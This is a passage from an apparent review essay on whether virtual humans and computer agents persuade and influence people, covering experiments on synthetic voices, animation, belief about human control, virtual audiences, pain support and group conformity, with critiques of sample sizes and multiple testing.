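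### Does a natural voice persuade?

People trusted the virtual counsellor more when she had a human voice (6.44 against 5.98 for the synthetic voice), found her information more credible and were more satisfied with her. They also rated her movements as better, although the animation was the same. The voice made no significant difference to how much she persuaded them.

In *A New Uncanny Valley?*, Do, McMahan and Wisniewski (2022) found a similar split with newer synthetic voices. They showed 79 people a video of a virtual woman arguing that university students should take a comprehensive final-year exam. She spoke with a recorded human voice, a standard synthetic voice or a more natural "neural" version of the same synthetic voice. Attitudes towards the exam shifted by almost the same amount in each group: 1.88 points with the human voice, 1.96 with the standard one and 2.00 with the neural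 one.

These averages are similar, but attitudes varied widely and only about 26 people heard each voice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two voices extends about 1.9 points either way, which is as large as the average shift. One voice could therefore have been much more persuasive than another without the study detecting it. Parmar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Stern and colleagues that also found no evidence of a difference in persuasion between human and synthetic speech.

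Listeners trusted the neural voice less than the human one. Do and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen into an uncanny valley for sound, because its occasional odd pauses stood out against otherwise natural speech. But listeners did not trust the neural voice significantly less than the standard one, so the results do not establish that there was such a valley.

The difference in trust came from the men, who rated both synthetic voices as less trustworthy than the human one. Women's ratings hardly varied. Gender differences are common in this research but follow no consistent pattern. Jerky animation affected men's decisions, whereas mismatched faces and voices bothered women more, and augmented gaze seemed to persuade only women. When researchers test many outcomes in small groups, some gender differences will appear by chance.

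### Real speakers and virtual ones

In *Can a Virtual Cat Persuade You?*, Zanbaka, Goolkasian and Hodges (2006) compared real people, virtual humans and virtual characters delivering the same persuasive passage. The virtual characters looked like an ogre or a cat, according to *Is Two Better than One?* (2019), a later paper on persuasive agents. The virtual speakers changed attitudes as much as the real people did and received more favourable ratings from participants. Both real and virtual speakers were more persuasive to listeners of the opposite sex.

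All the speakers used the same words, so listeners may have been persuaded mainly by the strength of the argument. People who think carefully about an argument tend to be less influenced by who is making it. A weaker argument or a distracted audience would be a stricter test of the cat's persuasiveness, because listeners would rely more on their impression of the speaker.

Dai and MacDorman (2018), in *The doctor's digital double*, varied both what the speaker said and how he looked. In their online experiment, 738 students played a patient who might have diabetes and met Dr Richards, who was either a filmed actor or a computer-generated copy of the actor. Both versions had the same recorded voice. An animator copied the actor's movements by hand, but the copy's expressions were less emphatic.

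Dr Richards was either kind or rude. The kind version reassured the patient, while the rude one checked his watch and joked that the patient was turning their body into crème brûlée. The researchers also varied how competent he seemed. At the end, a nurse told him either that he had won a fellowship or that a patient was suing him for malpractice. Students then rated, on a scale from −1 to 1, how likely they would be to follow his advice.

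| Comparison | Difference in intention to follow advice | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Kind rather than rude | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Fellowship rather than lawsuit | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Animated rather than filmed | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The animated doctor did slightly better than the real one, perhaps because students enjoyed the animated consultation more. This advantage was small compared with the effect of kindness, and it did not recur in a follow-up by the same team, *Creepy, but Persuasive* (2021). The follow-up had 441 participants and five versions of the doctor: the film, the animation, a cartoon, an animation with a face generated by a neural network, and the same face with its eyes enlarged by half.

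In the first study, rudeness had made the doctor seem eerier, so the effect of his appearance was hard to measure. This time, participants rated his eeriness from a seven-second clip before the consultation began. They found the three-dimensional animations eerier than the film or the cartoon. But the version they saw had no significant effect on their intention to follow his advice, or on the changes in diet and exercise they reported at least a week later.

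Kindness again made people more willing to follow the advice. It was also associated with a slightly greater increase in exercise, though it explained only about 1% of the variation and had no significant effect on diet. Participants who expressed a stronger intention to follow the advice did not change their diet or exercise significantly more than the others. Even stated intentions, which many of these experiments use to measure persuasion, are therefore an uncertain guide to what people will do.

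The two studies show that the doctor's behaviour mattered more than his looks, but this is not evidence that realistic behaviour matters more than realistic looks. Many real doctors are rude, so the rude doctor was no less realistic than the kind one. About 40% of his dialogue also differed between the two versions, so the effect came from what he said as well as how he said it.

### Ratings and decisions

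Better animation and human voices usually improve people's ratings of a character, and more realistic looks can raise trust and social presence, but effects on persuasion are rarer and inconsistent. Fewer men supported a computer-generated woman when her movement was jerky, yet in the counselling experiment the least animated version persuaded people most.

The meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and performance in older research, and the effects were small. An experiment needs about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of adding a face, and making the face behave more realistically had a smaller effect than that. Most of the experiments on movement and voice had far fewer people, so they could not rule out small effects on persuasion.

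People sometimes prefer a system that they perform worse with. Parmar and colleagues describe an experiment by Gong and Lai in which some people used a system with only a synthetic voice, while others heard a mixture of synthetic and human speech. Those who heard the mixture liked the system more and thought they had done better, but they actually did worse than those who heard only the synthetic voice.

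Across all the versions of the virtual counsellor, how much she changed people's commitment had a correlation of 0.007 with how much they trusted her and −0.005 with how credible they found her information. Trust ratings would therefore have given designers almost no help in choosing the version that would persuade users most.

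## What people believe about who is in control

Improving a character's movement and voice takes a lot of work, but an experimenter may need only one sentence to change whether people think a person is controlling it. If ethopoeia is right, changing that belief should make little difference to the character's influence.

### Performing in front of an audience

Some of the earliest evidence on belief comes from research on audiences. When others are watching, people tend to do worse at an unfamiliar task (social inhibition) and better at one they have mastered (social facilitation). Robert Zajonc explained both effects by proposing that an audience raises arousal, which makes people more likely to respond in their most automatic way. This helps with easy tasks but not with hard ones.

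In *Social inhibition in immersive virtual environments* (2003), Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth had people perform tasks alone or in front of two virtual humans. They told some participants that people controlled these observers and told others that programs did. *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012) reports that the observers impaired performance on a novel task when participants were told that people controlled them, but not when they were told that programs did. On a task that participants had already learned, observers said to be controlled by people did not improve performance.

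Hoyt and colleagues therefore reproduced the usual inhibition but not the usual facilitation. People who have mastered a task may have little room to improve, which would make facilitation harder to detect. Later experiments with virtual audiences have sometimes found inhibition, sometimes facilitation and often neither.

The inhibition is a problem for plain ethopoeia, since two watching figures provide the same social cues whoever controls them. Whether it supports the threshold model depends on why people did worse. The later version of the model predicts that belief should not matter if an audience raises arousal by reflex, but belief should matter if participants were worried about being judged, because few people worry about being judged by a program. Either way, comparing supposed people with supposed programs can't show whether a more realistic program would have had the same effect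 as a person. Researchers would have to vary the figures' behaviour as well to test that.

### Nodding and not nodding

In *Virtual Humans and Persuasion* (2007), Guadagno, Blascovich and colleagues varied how realistically virtual humans behaved and whether participants believed that a person was in control. Virtual humans with more natural behaviour were more influential. Von der Pütten and colleagues report that participants also felt more social presence when the behaviour was more realistic and when they believed that a person was in control. The two factors did not interact, which von der Pütten and colleagues count as evidence against the threshold model.

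A missing interaction is better evidence against the threshold model when the outcome is a change in attitude than when it is social presence. If ratings of social presence reflect the model's total of belief and realism, each factor should raise them separately, without any interaction. The threshold should appear only in what people go on to think or do.

Von der Pütten and colleagues then ran their own test with 83 people from the Los Angeles area, aged 18 to 65. They adapted the Rapport Agent, the virtual listener described earlier, to ask three questions in a recorded female voice. The questions were about the participant's most special experience of the previous day, the characteristics they were most proud of and the biggest disappointment in their life.

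The researchers told half the participants that the character was a program and the other half that it copied the head and body movements of another participant in a different room. In fact, everyone met the same agent. For about half of each group, it gave quick double nods in response to the participant's speech and movement, and an experimenter triggered a slower nod at the end of each answer. For the rest, it breathed, blinked and shifted posture but never nodded, so it seemed to be staring at them.

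Four differences were statistically significant:

| Outcome | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 226 with nodding, 119 without | 0.008 |
| Character seemed weak, naive or shy | More with nodding | 0.018 |
| Participant and character seemed aware of each other | More with nodding | 0.035 |
| Participant felt scared or ashamed | More with a supposed program | 0.022 |

People said nearly twice as much to the character that nodded, but they thought less of it. Von der Pütten and colleagues suggest that it seemed submissive because it nodded at everything. Adding a realistic behaviour can therefore make people talk more while lowering their opinion of the listener. But nodding had no significant effect on how much people revealed, as measured by how many characteristics they said they were proud of and how intimate a disappointment they described.

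The only significant effect of belief was that participants felt less shame when they thought they were facing a person. This is hard to interpret because shame usually depends on what other people might think, so the threshold model would suggest more of it.

### How many outcomes they tested

These four results look less impressive because the researchers analysed so many outcomes. They tested belief, nodding and the interaction between them on 20 measures, and separately coded the answers about disappointment. If belief had no real effect and the 20 tests of it were independent, chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the probability of at least one would be 64%.

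Nodding did better, with three effects, but none would be significant after a strict correction for 20 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0025. The effect on word count comes closest, but word counts varied widely among people who saw nodding, with a standard deviation of 221 around an average of 226, so a few very talkative people may account for much of the gap.

The researchers also count the lower opinion of the nodding character as support for revised ethopoeia, reasoning that people would judge a submissive human the same way. This is plausible, but they had hypothesised that nodding would strengthen social effects. If a better opinion and a worse one both count as stronger effects, the hypothesis is hard to disprove.

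The missing interaction is also weak evidence against the threshold model. Suppose the model is right and the supposed program that never nods has less influence than the other three versions. Nodding would then matter only for the supposed program, so the interaction would be as large as that character's shortfall in influence. With about 21 people in each group, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting the interaction only if the shortfall were about 1.2 standard deviations. Comparing that group directly with the other three combined would have been a better test, with the same chance of detecting a shortfall of about 0.7 standard deviations.

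The experiment shows that telling people a human controls a virtual listener has no large, general effect on how they respond to it. It cannot rule out a moderate effect, or one that appears only when the listener behaves badly.

### Comparing a virtual human with a text box

Appel and colleagues noticed that even the character that never nodded in the 2010 study had a human face, body and voice, so every participant saw plenty of social cues. To test whether belief matters more when there are fewer cues, they asked 90 people the same three questions, either through the nodding virtual human or as text on a screen. Participants answered aloud in both cases, and half of them believed that another participant was asking the questions.

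Belief again affected only one of 20 outcomes, social presence. Participants who thought they were dealing with a person gave an average rating of 4.18 out of 7, compared with 3.24 for those who thought it was a program. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations and, unlike the belief effect in 2010, would remain significant after correction for 20 tests (p = 0.001).

However, the questionnaire may have produced the difference. One item asks whether "the person" seems conscious and alive, and another asks whether participants feel they are in the presence of another person. Someone who has been told that they are talking to a program has good reason to disagree with both, whatever they felt during the conversation. Appel and colleagues recommend asking about "the interaction partner" instead.

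Participants felt more mutual awareness with the virtual human than with the text. They also reported paying it more attention and described it less negatively. Only the effect on mutual awareness would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Participants may have paid the virtual human more attention simply because they could miss a spoken question, whereas the written questions stayed on the screen.

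People did not say significantly more to the virtual human than to the text box. This is surprising, because nodding alone had nearly doubled the number of words in the 2010 experiment. Perhaps the nods worked less by encouraging people to talk than by preventing the discomfort of talking to someone who stared without reacting, a discomfort that a text box would not cause. Researchers could test this by comparing a nodding character, a motionless one and text in the same experiment.

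Belief and behaviour did not interact in Appel and colleagues' study either, but the study did not fully separate them. In the text version, questions from the supposed person appeared in a mock messenger window after a delay of 15 to 30 seconds, with a notice that the other participant was typing. Questions from the supposed program appeared in a plain window. These details made the story more believable, but they also made the supposed person's behaviour more realistic.

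Appel and colleagues argue that belief should have mattered under the threshold model because the questions were personal. But participants had little at stake, since they received $20 whatever they said and had no reason to think they would ever meet the other person. A job interview would be a fairer test of what the model predicts when the stakes are high.

### Encouragement during pain

A later experiment used pain instead of a conversation. In *Social support of virtual characters reduces pain perception*, Neumann, Andreatta and colleagues (2024) applied painful heat to the forearms of 97 people, most of them students, while a virtual character encouraged them with phrases like "You're doing a great job!" They set the temperature individually, and it averaged about 44°C.

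Each participant experienced four conditions in virtual reality. In one, a virtual human who nodded and smiled gave the encouragement, and in another, a motionless wooden figure gave it in a human voice. The other two had no character, and participants heard either neutral words such as "desk" or nothing. After each application of heat, they rated it from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Unpleasantness | Intensity |
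|---|---|---|
| Encouragement from virtual human | 56.1 | 60.9 |
| Encouragement from wooden figure | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Neutral words, no character | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| No words, no character | 64.1 | 66.5 |

Both characters significantly reduced ratings of pain. The virtual human reduced unpleasantness slightly more than the wooden figure did, but their effects on intensity did not differ significantly. Since the virtual human both looked and behaved more like a person, the study can't show which of these helped. It also had no silent character for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of encouragement from the effect of company.

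Neither character lowered participants' heart rates or skin conductance, so the encouragement may have changed how people described the pain more than how their bodies reacted to it. Politeness is less likely to explain the result than in many studies, because the researchers hid the character while participants gave their ratings.

The researchers told half the participants that another participant controlled both characters. To convince them, they mentioned this person in an email before the session and showed a video of how the control worked. A woman pretending to be the other participant came into the room, and participants later heard her asking for help during a staged technical fault. The researchers told the other half, correctly, that a computer controlled the characters.

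Belief had no significant effect on either rating of pain, but the deception hardly worked. At the end, participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far the virtual human had seemed to be under human control. Those who had heard about the other participant averaged 60.5, and the rest averaged 48.2. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.070), and it was smaller for the wooden figure.

A difference of 12 points is about an eighth of the distance between certainty that a program is in control and certainty that a person is. If the effect of belief is proportional, the experiment could have measured only about an eighth of it, so the full effect on pain would have had to be very large to be detected. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to change people's beliefs than of what would happen if they changed.

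This also makes the earlier results harder to interpret. Neither von der Pütten and colleagues nor Appel and colleagues report checking whether participants believed the instructions. If an elaborate performance with an actor moved belief by only 12 points, a short verbal introduction may have moved it even less.

### When belief makes a difference

Other experiments have found clearer effects of belief. In one by Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), which von der Pütten and colleagues describe, a computer interviewed people using recorded speech. Participants who thought they were talking to a human smiled more and filled more of their silences with sounds such as "um". But they did not rate the interviewer differently or feel any different. Smiles and fillers are signals to a listener, so people may produce fewer of them when they think nobody is there.

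Even Nass, who developed ethopoeia, found an effect of belief. With Morkes and Kernal, he had people work on a task with a partner by text. Some thought the partner was a person and others thought it was a computer. The partner joked with some people in each group. People responded socially when they thought the partner was a computer, but more strongly when they thought it was a person. According to Appel and colleagues, Nass's team concluded that talking to a computer is not the same as talking to a person through one, and that "socialness" may be a matter of degree.

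Belief may also affect learning. In *Learning from Avatars and Agents in Virtual Reality Environments*, Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz had participants study a passage about how fever works. They concluded that merely believing that an interaction is social improves complex learning. This agrees with Blascovich and Beall's prediction about computer-controlled teachers.

People sometimes respond more to a supposed program than to a supposed person. Zhang and colleagues report that Lucas and colleagues (2014) found participants more willing to disclose information to a virtual interviewer when they believed a computer controlled it. In the experiment by Bailenson and colleagues on personal space, participants moved farthest from supposed programs that walked into them. People have different expectations about whether a program or a person will pass on a secret or stop before a collision. These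 expectations can make people respond more to either one, even if neither is more socially influential in general.

### Three attempts to combine the evidence

In *Avatars Versus Agents* (2015), Fox, Ahn and colleagues pooled experiments that compared virtual characters believed to be controlled by people with those believed to be controlled by computer programs. Overall, characters had more social influence when participants believed a person controlled them. Zhang and colleagues add that, among studies using desktop computers, the difference was larger for objective measures than for subjective ones. It was also larger in cooperative and competitive tasks than in neutral ones.

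One of their findings is a problem for the threshold model, which predicts that belief should matter less as behaviour becomes more realistic. Belief made more difference when humans really controlled the character in both conditions than when programs did, even though humans presumably produced more realistic behaviour. But participants may not have believed that a person controlled a character that behaved like a crude program. If so, the studies that used programs did not change belief enough to reveal its effect. The comparison is also between studies that may have differed in many other ways.

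Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss (2023) analysed 20 studies with 911 participants, all in immersive virtual reality. They reported differences as Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. Participants felt more social presence (g = 0.65) and gave more favourable evaluations (g = 0.30) when they believed that a person, rather than a program, controlled the virtual human. This belief had no significant effect on behaviour. They conclude that deliberate social responses depend on the belief but automatic behaviours do not, as the later version of the threshold model predicts.

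Their data support a narrower conclusion, because social presence and evaluation are ratings. An effect of belief on ratings does not establish that belief affects decisions, such as whether to accept an argument or help someone. The presence ratings may also have the wording problem that Appel and colleagues found.

Zhou and colleagues conducted a much broader review. They included 162 studies, which covered robots and text chatbots as well as virtual humans, and analysed 23 types of response separately. In the table, a negative number means people showed less of the response towards agents than towards humans.

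| Response | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as able to act intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
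| Perceived social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Trust reported in questionnaires | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Social alignment | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

Social alignment, the category closest to influence in the everyday sense, includes taking a partner's advice, matching their movements and adjusting how far away to stand. The average difference was almost exactly zero, and the narrow confidence interval makes even a small average difference unlikely. But averaging such different responses could hide effects that cancel out, for example if people take less advice from an agent but keep farther away from it.

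### Why the syntheses disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Zhou and colleagues matched agents and humans on performance but allowed them to look and sound different, so some of their studies compared a robot with a person in the same room. People in those studies knew their partner was a machine, but they could also see that it was made of metal or plastic.

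People rated agents as clearly less likeable than humans when the two looked different (g = −0.54), but hardly less likeable when they looked the same (g = −0.06). For competence, the gap shrank from −0.61 to −0.17. Neither remaining difference was significant, which suggests that appearance explains much of what might otherwise look like prejudice against machines. But the studies with matching appearance also differed in other ways, so appearance may not explain the whole change.

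In some studies, participants only read a description of an encounter and imagined how they would respond. They attributed much less responsibility to agents than to humans (−0.63), whereas in real-time interactions the difference was smaller and not significant (−0.19). For qualities such as rapport and empathy, the difference was −0.71 in imagined encounters and 0.08 in real ones. With only a label and a short description, people probably rely on their general opinion of machines. In an actual conversation, they can also judge by how the partner behaves.

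Felnhofer and colleagues found a gap in social presence of 0.65 in virtual reality, more than twice the 0.28 that Zhou and colleagues found across all media. Differences in medium and sample may explain this. However, Zhou and colleagues had only nine studies of social presence, and their estimate was sensitive to how they handled missing results, so the true gap could be about the same in virtual reality as across all media.

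The three syntheses seem to conflict most over behaviour. Fox and colleagues found larger differences in objective measures, Felnhofer and colleagues found none in behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues found large differences in some behaviours and none in others. Behaviour is too broad a category to summarise with a single result. A synthesis mostly of economic games could find a large effect of belief, while one mostly of studies of gaze and distance could find none, even if every study were accurate. The studies in Felnhofer and colleagues' synthesis also averaged only about 46 participants, so it could have missed modest effects.

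Zhou and colleagues found that people were much less generous to agents and felt less moral concern in dealing with them. But their strategic choices in economic games hardly differed, even though these choices were just as deliberate. The threshold model distinguishes reflexes from considered decisions and low stakes from high ones, but neither distinction explains this difference very well. Perceived mind may explain it better, since people may see little point in being generous to something they think cannot feel.

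Consistent with this explanation, Kothgassner and colleagues (2017) found that people behaved less prosocially in real life after avatars had excluded them, but not after agents had. Exclusion by a person can feel like a deliberate slight, while exclusion by a program may seem more like a software fault.

Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and no study that used generative AI met their criteria. The agents in the included studies relied on older software, scripts or hidden human operators. The results therefore describe how people responded to agents before fluent conversation with a program became common.

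### When control changes hands

Belief and behaviour usually stay fixed throughout an experiment. In two of the four conditions in the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, however, control switched between the live experimenter and her recordings after the second of five answers. The introduction was always correct at the start.

The table gives the median for each condition on scales from 1 to 7. For perceived agency, 1 means a computer program and 7 a real human.

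| Introduced as | Control | Perceived agency | Likeability | Co-presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Recorded throughout | 3.83 | 4.33 | 5.25 |
| Program | Recorded, then live | 4.67 | 5.00 | 5.92 |
| Person | Live, then recorded | 5.67 | 4.67 | 5.50 |
| Person | Live throughout | 6.17 | 6.00 | 6.33 |

Perceived agency depended mostly on how a character was introduced. A character introduced as a person seemed more human even if a recording gave the last three answers. How much participants liked a character depended on its behaviour. Among characters with the same introduction and the same kind of control at the start, participants significantly preferred those under live control at the end.

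Perceived agency also moved towards the real controller after each switch, though not significantly, which makes the contrast between belief and liking less sharp. Among characters introduced as programs, a switch to live control was associated with a rise of 0.84 in median perceived agency and 0.67 in median liking. Beliefs may have changed somewhat, but not enough to outweigh the effect of the introduction or to be detectable with 24 participants.

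Live control probably helped because the experimenter could respond to the participant. She used the same scripts and voice as in the recordings, with similar gestures, but could adjust her timing, expression and gaze. One participant noticed that characters did not respond when the participant waved back. However, in the conditions with more live control, it also came later in the conversation, so participants may have liked these characters more because they remembered the end most clearly. The two switches did not differ significantly in liking or co-presence, so comparing them doesn't settle this.

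Zhang and colleagues think their results fit the threshold model better than ethopoeia, because both belief and behaviour seemed to shape social responses. But their design can't show that belief affected liking. Characters introduced as people always began under live control, so every difference in introduction came with a difference in behaviour. Behaviour alone could have produced the whole pattern, as revised ethopoeia would predict. To separate the effects of belief and behaviour, the researchers would also have to introduce some recorded characters as people and some live ones as programs.

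The researchers also measured how long participants looked at the character, how much they moved their heads and what they remembered of its answers, and found no significant differences between conditions. The gaze result is weak evidence either way because the eye tracking was unreliable. About a quarter of the measurements recorded no gaze at the character.

After the interviews, the researchers told participants that control might have changed, then asked them to watch recordings of their conversations and move a slider to show who seemed to be in control at each moment. Even with this warning, participants' judgments did not shift significantly after either switch. They changed significantly only for the character under live control throughout, which seemed increasingly human as the conversation went on.

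Participants used the same behaviour as evidence for opposite conclusions, which may explain why an introduction is so hard to overturn. Ten people took a character's greeting wave as a sign of human control and five took it as a sign of a program; three people did both. Smooth movement seemed human to some, but one participant found a character "too smooth". Thirteen people took unexplained pauses before an answer as computer processing, while 19 took visible signs of thinking as evidence of a person.

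One participant said that believing a person was in control may have led them to interpret delays as thinking. If this is common, belief not only adds to the effect of behaviour, as in the threshold model, but also changes how people interpret that behaviour. The same pause could seem thoughtful when people believe a person is in control and slow when they believe a program is.

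## Pressure from groups and authorities

Most of the characters so far dealt with people one at a time. A group can exert a different kind of pressure, because anyone who disagrees with it has to do so alone. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. *Quantifying the Effect of Social Presence on Online Social Conformity* (Wijenayake, van Berkel and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants went along with them 36.8% of the time.

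In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two motives for conforming. In normative conformity, people go along with the group to fit in, even if they privately disagree. In informational conformity, they change their answer because the others may know better. The distinction matters for virtual humans because only normative conformity requires someone whose approval is worth having. People can accept information without responding socially to its source, as when they take an answer from a calculator.

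### Asch's experiment in virtual reality

Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou ran three experiments based on Asch's, the third with other colleagues. Kyrlitsias (2021) describes all three in a doctoral thesis, *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments*.

In the first study, 13 participants sat at the end of a row of five agents, and another nine did the task alone. The agents gave wrong answers on 8 of the 12 rounds, but this had almost no effect on participants' answers. The two groups together gave three wrong answers out of 264. Participants also took no longer to answer, on average, when the agents were wrong.

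When the researchers looked at the rounds in order, however, they found that participants slowed down when the agents switched from right answers to wrong ones and sped up when the agents switched back. They took this as a sign of social pressure. Surprise is at least as likely an explanation, since someone who hears five voices give an absurd answer may check the lines again without caring what the speakers think. The people who did the task alone heard no answers, so comparing the groups can't rule this out. The agents also switched only five times, and the researchers found the pattern after their planned comparison had failed. They did not vary the agents' gaze in this experiment.

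They did so in the second study, which had 52 participants and four agents. Depending on the version, the agents either turned to look at whoever was answering, including the participant, or stared straight ahead. Some participants heard recorded instructions saying that people in other labs controlled the agents, and others heard that a program did.

Only 4 of the 52 participants ever gave a wrong answer. But 27 of the 52 were controls, whose agents were always right, so the rate among people under pressure was 4 out of 25, or 16%. Those four people gave seven wrong answers between them, out of 200 opportunities:

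| Wrong answers under pressure | Told that a program was in control | Told that people were in control |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stared ahead | 1 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Agents looked at whoever was answering | 0 of 56 | 2 of 48 |

Neither gaze nor belief significantly affected the number of wrong answers, but more realistic gaze raised social presence from 3.16 to 3.81 out of 5.

Realistic gaze may still increase conformity. The experiment had a floor effect, meaning that nearly everyone had the lowest possible score. A participant who felt great pressure but resisted it would have answered correctly and received the same score as one who felt none. Suppose realistic gaze doubled the chance that someone would give in at least once, from 10% to 20%. In groups of 12 and 13, the researchers would expect about one person to give in without it and two or three with it, a difference that could easily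 be due to chance.

The result does rule out a very large effect. If agents that looked at participants had been as influential as Asch's groups, the bottom row of the table would show about 38 wrong answers instead of two.

### A harder task

For the third experiment, the researchers made the lines harder to compare by showing them for only five seconds. They also had the participant and the agents introduce themselves by first name, age and occupation, so that participants would feel less anonymous. Each of the six scored sets of lines appeared twice, once with the agents answering correctly and once with them answering incorrectly. A participant's conformity score was the number of mistakes they made after the agents answered incorrectly minus the number they made after the agents answered correctly, which removes mistakes they would have made anyway.

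This time people followed the agents. The average score was 1.47 out of 6, and 63% of the 38 participants conformed to some extent. Some of that 63% may have made an extra mistake by chance, but the average difference was significant both with and without eye contact.

Eye contact again made the agents feel more socially present. It also made participants less confident in their answers, but it barely changed how much they conformed. The average conformity score was 1.55 with eye contact and 1.39 without (p = 0.82). Participants who reported more social presence did not conform more either. The correlation was slightly negative in both groups, but not significant.

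This is better evidence about gaze than the second experiment provides, because participants' scores had room to go up or down. However, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of eye contact extends about 1.5 answers either way, which is as large as the average score. The experiment therefore shows that people will follow agents that never look at them, but it does not rule out an effect of eye contact.

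In their 2020 journal article *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments*, Kyrlitsias, Michael-Grigoriou and colleagues suggest that participants conformed because they thought the agents might be right. People tend to trust computers with tasks like comparing lines, so an agent's answer could be useful even if the agent did not seem human.

Two earlier experiments that Kyrlitsias reviews support this explanation. Midden and colleagues (2015) had people judge lines alongside real people, computers with webcams, or virtual humans on screens. When the task was easy, participants conformed only to the real people. In a follow-up without the real people, participants conformed when the lines disappeared after 3.5 seconds, but about as much to the plain computers as to the virtual humans. Hertz and Wiese (2016) let people revise their answers after seeing the answer of a single computer,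 robot or virtual human. People conformed more when the lines appeared more briefly, but how human the adviser looked made no difference.

None of these researchers directly established why participants conformed. A simple test would be to ask participants to answer again in private. Those who had only wanted to fit in should now report what they saw, while those who had taken the agents' answers as information should stick with those answers.

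### Betting with virtual players

People in the line experiments could use the agents' answers to be right, but there is no correct answer when gamblers decide how much to bet. In 2001, Swinth and Blascovich had people play 20 hands of blackjack in a virtual casino, first alone with the dealer and then with two other players. The researchers programmed the other players to bet less than, the same as or more than the participant's average bet in the first round. Kyrlitsias reports that participants lowered their bets when the others bet less and raised them when the others bet more.

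In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) told some participants that people controlled the other players and told the rest that programs did. This made no difference to how much participants conformed. The result is awkward for Blascovich's threshold model, which predicts that such beliefs matter more for deliberate acts, such as choosing a bet, than for automatic ones.

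A defender of the model could reply that little was at stake, or that the players behaved realistically enough for blackjack, which requires little action. Another, less social explanation is that seeing large bets may make them seem normal, whoever places them. Researchers could test this by displaying the same bets on an empty table. If participants still adjusted their own bets, they would be responding to the size of the bets rather than to the players.

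### Better ratings, less conformity

In an experiment by Lee and Nass, students learned the opinions of one to four fictional participants, who appeared as text boxes, stick figures with speech bubbles or animated characters with facial expressions and body movements. The students rated the animated characters as the most trustworthy, competent and socially attractive, but conformed most to the text boxes (reported in Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma, *Mobile Health Interventions*, 2019).

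This would be a striking example of ratings and influence moving in opposite directions. However, Wijenayake and colleagues cite the same comparison as evidence that more humanlike characters seem more attractive and trustworthy and therefore produce more conformity. Grekin and colleagues are more specific, because they report ratings separately from conformity and say that the result for text was unexpected. But because the two descriptions differ so much, the study shouldn't be given much weight by itself.

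If the text boxes did have more influence, the students may have found it easier to believe that a person was behind plain text than behind an animated character, since other people often appear as text online. The animation could also have distracted them from the opinions, as Parmar and colleagues suggested about their virtual counsellor's gestures. Asking students who they thought had written the opinions would help distinguish these explanations.

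Wijenayake and colleagues also ran an online quiz in which people gave an answer, saw how others had answered and could then change their own. They varied whether the others had generic or personalised avatars, whether the group could discuss each question and whether everyone could see the final answers. People conformed 30% of the time. The type of avatar had no overall effect, but people conformed most when they had discussed the question and their answer would be public, and least when neither was true.

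Public answers should matter mainly for normative conformity, because people can't win a group's approval with answers the group never sees. Being able to respond to others and be seen by them therefore seems to have mattered more in this quiz than their pictures did. This gives some support to the view that behaviour matters more than looks, although discussion gives people new arguments as well as a stronger sense of company.

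### Judging people's character

Kyrlitsias and colleagues predicted that social presence would increase conformity on questions where people trust humans more than computers, such as moral questions. Moral questions are also a harder test because people may be reluctant to change their minds about right and wrong just to agree with strangers.

Bocian and colleagues asked people to read 20 short descriptions of someone behaving badly, such as a head cheerleader booing her own school's team, and to decide whether the person was mainly good or mainly bad. Participants first answered privately at home. About two weeks later, they answered again after three others, who always contradicted the participant's original answer.

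In the first study, the three others were real people working for the researchers, and 103 Polish students changed their answers 43% of the time. In the second, the others were characters in virtual reality, and the participants were 138 British students. Those who thought people controlled the characters changed their answers 30% of the time, and those who thought AI controlled them did so 26% of the time. The difference was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point higher for the AI group to 9 points higher for the human group.

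Some of these changes would have happened without any pressure, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way twice. Neither study had a control group to measure this. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgements are fairly stable, citing correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between judgements made about a week apart. But if the same correlations held for these good-or-bad answers, and the answers were evenly split, people would change 15% to 20% of them without any pressure. The pressure from the virtual group might then account for only about ten percentage points.

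Group pressure probably accounts for some of the changes. If people were only changing their answers at random, about as many would switch from "good" to "bad" as the other way, and the overall balance would stay roughly the same. But the balance shifted significantly on 12 or 13 of the 20 descriptions in the virtual groups. This isn't conclusive, since people may judge others differently in company than at home.

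Bocian and colleagues think the threshold model best explains why real people had more influence than virtual ones, because real people are higher in both perceived agency and behavioural realism. The virtual characters behaved unrealistically. They sat almost motionless, occasionally turning their heads, and never spoke. Their answers appeared as text on a whiteboard.

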